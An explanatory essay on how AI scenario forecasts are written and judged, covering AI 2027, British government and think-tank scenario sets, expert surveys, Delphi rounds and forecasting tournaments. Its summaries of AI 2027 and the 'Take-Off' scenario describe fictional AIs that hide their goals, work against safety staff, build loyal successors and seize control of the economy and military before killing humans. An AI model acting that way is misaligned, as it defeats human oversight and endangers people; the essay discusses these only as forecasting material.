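# How scenario forecasts of AI progress are made, reviewed and judged

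## What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a story of future events, with dates, that its authors think could well happen. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use scenarios to think through, in particular, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as they race to build such systems, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly all humans in 2030.

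On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* a scenario forecast (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). He described it as one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to the team, and added that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. The claim to likelihood separates a scenario forecast from fiction and from advocacy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group published in 2026, also describes how advanced AI might go, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their notes to an interview with Kokotajlo, present it as a proposal and not a prediction. The stated aim of *AI 2027* is to predict accurately, without making a recommendation.

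### Neighboring forms

Most forecasts answer a single question. For example, after AI 2027 appeared, a skeptic named Diego Basch bet its team $100 that no AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding work of the best engineers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply. A forecaster can give the probability of reaching that milestone by the deadline, say 40 percent, without explaining how it would happen.

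A story has to explain how its outcome comes about, and each step it adds makes the whole story less likely to be true. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a fully worked-out story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 percent. Some steps in AI 2027 are much less likely than that 80 percent. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs end up with.

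Kokotajlo thinks writing a scenario is still worthwhile because spelling out the steps exposes gaps in reasoning that a single number would hide. He and Lifland have run sessions in which people spend a couple of hours writing their own history of the coming decades. He told Frazier that several participants listed the advances they expected soon, put superintelligence fifteen years after that, and then shortened their estimates because they could not say what would take so long. This is an organizer's anecdote, and writing a detailed scenario can also mislead people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed account more probable than a less detailed statement contained in it, even though it cannot be. The sessions may therefore have corrected errors in the participants' estimates or introduced new ones.

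An exploratory scenario set consists of several contrasting futures, with no claim that any one is the most likely. Planners use it to test their plans. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes two ways such a set can help. People may learn early signs of which future they are in, or they may find features common to all the futures and plan around those.

The two endings of AI 2027 share one history up to the autumn of 2027 and diverge only over how the leading company responds to warning signs, so they are not really a set of this kind. Kokotajlo told Frazier that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a whole range of possibilities. Neither ending describes a slow decade of AI progress, so a reader cannot use them to test whether a plan would survive one.

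### Two traditions

The narrative side of scenario forecasting goes back to the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute. According to strategy+business, RAND analyst Herman Kahn began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about the many ways hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, a small group of planners at the oil company Shell, including Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, drew on the Hudson Institute's expertise in 1967 for the company's first long-term studies of alternative futures.

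Wack came to see scenarios as a replacement for forecasts. In a 1985 article, he argued that companies would not solve their planning problem by perfecting their techniques or hiring better forecasters, because the future had become a moving target and no single "right" projection followed from past behavior. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), he reasoned that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well in quiet times and fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs warning.

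Later practice was more varied than Wack's argument suggests. *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) reports so many techniques that one earlier reviewer spoke of "methodological chaos". Some of them, descended from work at RAND, attached probabilities to scenarios.

In the other tradition, forecasters give probabilities and are scored on their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments of this kind, using questions that events would later settle. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They report the main result, that the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or exceed those of experts on well-specified questions, but they doubt that it carries over to AGI. In one tournament on existential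 risk, the best generalist forecasters and the subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion, and nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which group deserves more weight.

A scenario forecast combines Kahn's storytelling with Tetlock's aim of holding forecasters to account. Unlike Wack, scenario forecasters say which future they think is likely. AI 2027 had staff from both traditions. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative.

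### "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

Kokotajlo had written a scenario forecast once before. He posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) on LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It covers 2022 to 2026, and he wrote the years in order, taking each as given when he wrote the next. In the scenario, chatbots draw huge excitement in 2023 and then some disappointment. China and the United States fight over chips in 2024. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious work. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to its end but published only the part up to 2026. He expected the world to diverge from it quickly, and challenged anyone who criticized him for that to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

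Collier reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo in 2026 and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo conceded some clear misses. He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, and developers to get capable agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Collier and Kokotajlo used no scoring rule, and Kokotajlo admitted that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to grade.

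AI 2027 was the sequel, and this time Kokotajlo had a team. He, Lifland and Larsen worked on it full time at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that he directs. Dean handled computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents. The fictional company, OpenBrain, turns its models to AI research, and by early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. The race ending then passes these milestones:

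| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
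| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that its newest system is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs successors loyal to itself, gains control of the economy and the military, and finally uses a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building its systems and gets AI that follows its instructions, which leaves the oversight committee in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. Lifland told Filan that humanity only barely gets by even in the slowdown ending.

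Five research supplements accompany the AI 2027 scenario, and its *Research* page lists what each has to justify. The compute forecast supports the scenario's depiction of models trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The timelines forecast covers when a superhuman coder arrives, and the takeoff forecast covers the year or so from then to superintelligence. A supplement on AI goals explains why the systems' goals differ from those their developers intended, and one on security explains why theft of the models is plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. Some supplements deserve that credit more than others. By Lifland's account, the compute numbers went straight into the scenario, while the timelines and takeoff work came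 late and mainly explains the team's reasoning.

The scenario's site had almost a million visitors within weeks of release, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. US Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read the scenario, in an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, recommended it as a way to notice important questions. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 will turn out less accurate than the 2021 essay. Tetlock is one of the possible judges of the bet.

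### Dates, probabilities and checks

Much of the argument over AI 2027 has been about its title, and following it takes only some basic probability. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread 100 percentage points over the possible dates, which gives a probability distribution. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and leaves the other 45 percent for later years or never, with no single later year above 10 percent. The mode, the most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived, falls in 2029.

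The AI 2027 team was in a similar position. In November 2025 they added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's post explains such a gap. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest each have a 30 percent chance, a story built from likely events leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66 percent, and any of them could delay AI. A scenario built from the most likely next steps therefore tends to move faster than its authors' median forecast.

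Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Measuring calibration requires many questions with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI because it has not arrived, and that skill on short, precise questions may not transfer to long, vague ones.

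Where records are missing, forecasters rely on judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking informed people for probabilities, dates or quantities. Their answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Forecasters also run tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or AI systems while a facilitator moves the situation forward. The players' choices suggest what real actors might do. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and 8 to 14 people.

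Journal peer review is the usual check on academic work. An author sends a manuscript to an independent editor, who rejects it or picks experts to review it, usually without telling the author their names. The reviewers report errors, weak evidence and overstated conclusions. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. If asked for changes, the author revises the paper and answers the reviewers point by point, sometimes over several rounds. AI 2027's authors instead circulated drafts, received comments from more than 100 people and decided themselves what to change. Publishing outside journals is common in this field. Sarma and colleagues note that most of the influential work appears on blogs, forums and the sites of research organizations.

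Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal because they have no track record and small changes in assumptions move the dates so much. They still advise governments to use forecasts in planning, much as a defense ministry prepares for a war it considers unlikely. For that purpose, a scenario only needs to be plausible and serious. But someone who changes a law, an investment or a career because superhuman AI is probably a few years away is relying on the estimate itself. Kokotajlo never promised that every detail would be true, so that cannot be the standard. What standard should a scenario forecast meet before a reader relies on it that much?

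## Choosing the form and writing the storyline

A team describing the future of AI must first decide how many scenarios to write. The AI Futures Project wrote one very detailed storyline with two endings. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, wrote five contrasting stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also wrote five, some with alternative endings.

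One argument for writing a single storyline is that each one takes a lot of work. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work. A team that spread the same effort over five stories would research each of them less. Kokotajlo also thinks dated storylines make disagreements easier to locate. If two people each write one, they can find the year in which their accounts diverge and later check whose was closer to what happened.

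The argument for describing several futures is that nobody knows enough to pick one. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation will not resolve the uncertainty. A government that accepts this will want policies that work in very different futures. However, a set of scenarios like this does not show whether superintelligence is likely this decade.

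### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked alone for the first couple of months, and the others joined later. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. The version that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024.

Writing events in chronological order forces an author to ask how people would react to what has just happened. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo noticed that once one company pulled ahead, its rivals would have a reason to call for safety regulation. He told Sun that he would not have thought of this otherwise.

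For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends became a poor guide from 2027, when the AIs in the story speed up AI research itself. At that point the team would stop writing, run tabletop exercises and look for ideas in what the players did. The pace they chose for 2027 was roughly their median guess, but they thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

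The team had no comparable method for politics. An early draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law, which it never did. They avoided forecasting the 2024 presidential election because it would be over before they published. For 2028, they asked people in Washington who would win, found that nobody knew, and chose Vance. Kokotajlo told Sun that readers should not make much of that choice. Someone who reads only the story cannot easily tell a guess like this from a date the team spent months modeling.

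The authors say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote, asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there, and arrived at the slowdown ending after several attempts. The slowdown ending is therefore their best guess about how things could go well after a bad start. They prefer the decision to slow down, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in that branch.

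Alexander joined toward the end and rewrote the text several times while the others worked through outside comments and built the website. Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess throughout. But better prose can make a forecast more convincing without adding evidence.

### Scenario-writing workshops

The team's template for writing workshops allows 75 minutes. Participants spend the first 35 on the run-up to the first AGI: when it arrives, who builds it, how far behind the competitors are, how its developers try to make it safe, and whether anyone steals it. They spend the other 40 on what follows, including whether AI takes over AI research, how governments respond and what finally happens to humanity.

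The template tells participants to give their best guess and not to entertain anyone or prove a point. Kokotajlo had seen people write without that instruction at an earlier workshop held by AI Impacts, a small forecasting group. Some wrote dated timelines, while others wrote short fiction about a character's day in 2035. In a longer version of the workshop that he described to Sun, people wrote for three hours and then read one another's work for an hour. The organizers taped the scenarios to a wall in order, from the fastest AI progress to the slowest.

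The exercise has its own bias, because participants are asked to describe how AGI "is eventually created in year X". Anyone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive can say so only by ignoring the instructions.

The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to AI 2027. It received about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor. He marked down one in which life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly took over, and another in which a speech by the Pope led to global governance. He also considered whether a story was coherent and whether it skipped important questions, and he conceded that all of this was a matter of judgment.

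### The Government Office for Science

GO-Science made its first set in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out the procedure, which drew on more than 70 experts:

1. The team listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
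2. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Capability ran from systems that answer requests under human oversight to a first AGI that can set its own goals.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and struck out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted, and the team used the votes to pick five that were diverse and interesting.
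4. The team wrote a narrative for each, explaining how the world got from the present to 2030. At this stage it replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty (2023 set) | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
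| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

None of the stories includes new UK government policy, so officials can add their own proposal to each one and ask what it would change. GO-Science acknowledges that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible. It also left out any largely favorable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. Anyone who reads the set as a forecast will get too gloomy a picture.

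The June 2026 update keeps the basic method but has six uncertainties. Reviewers' comments led GO-Science to treat job losses and AI use separately, since people may use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The team rewrote all five stories and grouped them by the pace of AI progress. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates in "Take-Off". For balance, the team included "Augmented Growth", in which labor markets adapt, allies agree on safety standards and the economy booms.

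The low end of the 2023 set's capability scale for 2030 described systems limited to "call and response". In the 2026 set, even the AI of Slow Burn writes nearly all code by 2030, and GO-Science reports that AI had already developed from passive chatbots into increasingly autonomous agents. AI had passed the 2023 set's lower extreme about four years early, which shows that a set of scenarios can cover the wrong range even though it makes no prediction.

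Take-Off resembles the race in AI 2027, with a narrow American lead over China, safety giving way to speed, and AI systems that hide goals they picked up in training. GO-Science has AI overtake experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 but does not estimate how likely this is.

### The Centre for Future Generations

CFG worked on its set of scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement.

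Nine such questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out a full US–China arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as such a priority. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and drafted them year by year. Scenarios that started similarly shared the same text until some event separated them.

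Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but in response to the comments it added a second ending in which the rivalry continues. It considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted readers to focus on the decisions that lead to each future.

CFG names three limits. AI moved so fast that the team added some late developments, including the release of competitive models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, without structured outside review. To keep the stories readable, the team left out most day-to-day disruption and most changes in particular industries. Some perspectives may also be missing from the expert group, partly because several people the team wanted could not take part fully.

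Filtering the scenarios creates another problem. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse matters more to policymakers. It says such futures are not unlikely. Leaving them out is a sensible way to choose test cases, but the resulting set cannot show how common harmful outcomes would be. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* lists as a takeaway that non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from outside the scenarios.

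### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. The author of a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the author asks what happens next and whether every government and company is still acting in its own interest. If the author can't write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

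The project's essay on the practice, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain suspects in autumn 2027 that its newest AI is working against it, while its Chinese rival is only two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it carries on, but stopping would give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to influence this choice, because the company is unlikely to be taken to court if it loses control of a superintelligence.

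A supporter of liability can answer that the real danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts survive and the law works. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer, and also that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. The test's result therefore depends heavily on the starting scenario. It shows that liability does not fix the situation in AI 2027, but people who expect a different future can reasonably keep supporting it. Passing the test does not prove much either. The essay compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but which is not enough to win the contract.

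### Plan A, the prescriptive scenario

The essay also announced a scenario about what the US government should do. Kokotajlo had told Sun that it would be another branch of AI 2027, but it came out as a separate work, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo and Larsen are among its six authors, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on 9 July 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario took up most of the team's time for a year.

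In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the authors stipulated that the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own incentives, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. They therefore had to find reasons for China to sign the agreement. They decided that China would share American fears about AI and would gain from an enforced tie because it was behind.

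They also tested the story as they wrote. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before anyone built a superhuman coder, but noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. So they went back and added an earlier crash program to develop it. This change also altered the team's own policy priorities.

Some of the dates are based on calculations. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough. That gives the two countries about a decade to use the agreement. The final leap to superintelligence in 2040 has a weaker basis. Alexander writes that it comes so soon "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of 2040 wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them that time.

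According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. They published it anyway because they think it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Plan A's mixture of hope and prediction confused many readers. The researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the drafts, objected that readers could not tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism, a critique Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A supplement separates the two, but people who read only the story will miss it. AI 2027 is easier to interpret in this respect because every event in it is supposed to be a guess.

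### How each form goes wrong

A single storyline can easily become too smooth, because it leaves out shocks that are individually unlikely. Judges who mark down surprising entries encourage authors to leave them out. To correct for this, an author could stop at the end of each year in the story and ask how any of the factors CFG discarded would change the plot. These include a global recession, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a public revolt against AI.

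A set of scenarios can be so broad that it supports almost any decision. GO-Science drew three "low regret" areas for action from its five 2023 scenarios: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. Most officials could have produced that list without the scenarios. On harder questions, such as how freely companies should release powerful models, GO-Science set out the trade-offs and left the choice to policymakers. The 2026 set is deliberately broad because it has to serve every department, and GO-Science asks each one to work out what the scenarios would mean for its own field.

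Even a detailed version for one department would lack probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only if Take-Off happens. The safeguard is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5 percent chance. GO-Science doesn't estimate that chance, so the department has to get an estimate elsewhere, usually by asking experts.

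## Asking experts for estimates

To get a probability for Take-Off from people who know about AI, a department can survey thousands of researchers once, lead a small group through several rounds, run a scored tournament, question the same panel repeatedly, or read what a few well-known forecasters have published. These methods produce dates that are decades apart, partly because they draw on different people and partly because of how the question is asked.

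### One-off surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third survey, from October 2023. The team looked for the email addresses of people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, and wrote to the 20,066 it could find. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about the future of AI. After a $50 reward raised the response rate in a small trial group, the team offered it to everyone. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the working addresses. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

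Each respondent gave three estimates for every milestone. Half of them gave the number of years until they thought it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to have happened. The other half estimated how likely it was to happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The team then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve gave it a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

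The survey's later date of 2116 came from a separate question about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks, and both questions were about what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. The gap also appears in every edition of the survey. Respondents to the first edition, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), predicted full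 automation in 122 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecasts in the fourth edition were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

Experts' estimates depend even on whether a survey asks for the year by which an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year. In 2023, respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

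The choice of respondents also affects the estimates. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a conference devoted to human-level AI expected every milestone sooner, and with more certainty, than those at the two general conferences. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds people to survey.

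Small surveys can produce very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 22 percent said that AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. A sample of that size and origin cannot show what the whole field believes. The survey also used a looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

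### Delphi rounds

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for forecasting. Unlike a survey, it lets participants learn what the others said before they give a final answer. A facilitator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately. The facilitator then summarizes the answers and the reasons without naming anyone, sends the summary back and invites the experts to revise. Two or more rounds produce a group estimate, along with the arguments of those who still disagree. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. But people may also move toward the group's answer just because it is the group's answer, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

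Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the method to decide what forecasters should study. They invited 32 people, mostly with experience in economics or forecasting, and 15 answered four open questions. The facilitators merged similar answers and sent them back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One of the highest priorities was how to check forecasts when only some of their predicted dates have passed. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method with 272 experts. Studies like these can help a scenario team choose its subjects, but the team still needs another source for its dates.

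### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament adds scores and prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other possible causes of global catastrophe, and 89 superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments on world events. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments, revising their forecasts along the way. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon, so it also asked participants to predict one another's answers.

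The persuasion mostly failed, and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Wording may affect numbers this small even more than it affects dates. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

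By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given an average probability of about 25 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. The largest surprise was the gold-medal score that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

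The experts' lead on AI is based on only four questions. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2022 was likely to miss all four, so the questions are almost a single test. But the size of the error is still hard to dismiss, especially for the superforecasters, who are known for well-calibrated probabilities.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

Forecast dates can shift between surveys because researchers have changed their minds or because different researchers replied. Asking the same people again separates the two causes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an early attempt, a 2019 survey that included some of the researchers from the 2016 survey. Their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

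*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a larger attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute. It sends its members new questions roughly every month, collects probabilities and quantities along with written reasons, and compares the answers of different groups. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. These experts are a much broader group than those in the AI Impacts surveys, and most of them do not build AI.

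An early question came close to what a department worried about Take-Off would want to know. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and in the rapid scenario AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, but it announced the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23 percent, yet believe that rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote. The department should therefore not put that 23 percent into its calculation.

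The panel's date for AGI depends on how the question was worded. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does.

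If the condition holds, the experts' figures give a 50 percent chance of AGI before 2050 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. For someone who holds exactly these views and gives the condition an 80 percent chance, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens around 2057 or 2058. The headline "AGI by 2050" is therefore several years too early as a summary of the experts' overall view.

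The same wave showed how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Experts and superforecasters predicted the longest time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, the longest was an hour and a half when the wave opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

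In the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, experts forecast what would follow from different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts also forecast that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress, compared with 85 with slow progress, but that there would be little difference in how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

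Conditional forecasts like these suit scenario writers because each event in a scenario follows from earlier ones. An author who assumes rapid AI progress can look up what a few hundred informed people think would follow. But only one rate of progress will occur, so only the forecasts for that rate can be checked against events.

### A few named forecasters

The easiest method is to read people who publish their own dates. They choose a milestone, explain their reasoning and publicly revise their dates when something surprises them. The AI Futures Project does this, and it also uses its members' judgments for many of the numbers in its timeline model. Named forecasters can explain their views at greater length than a questionnaire allows, and readers can check their record later. However, most of these forecasters already think AI matters enormously, and they read one another's work.

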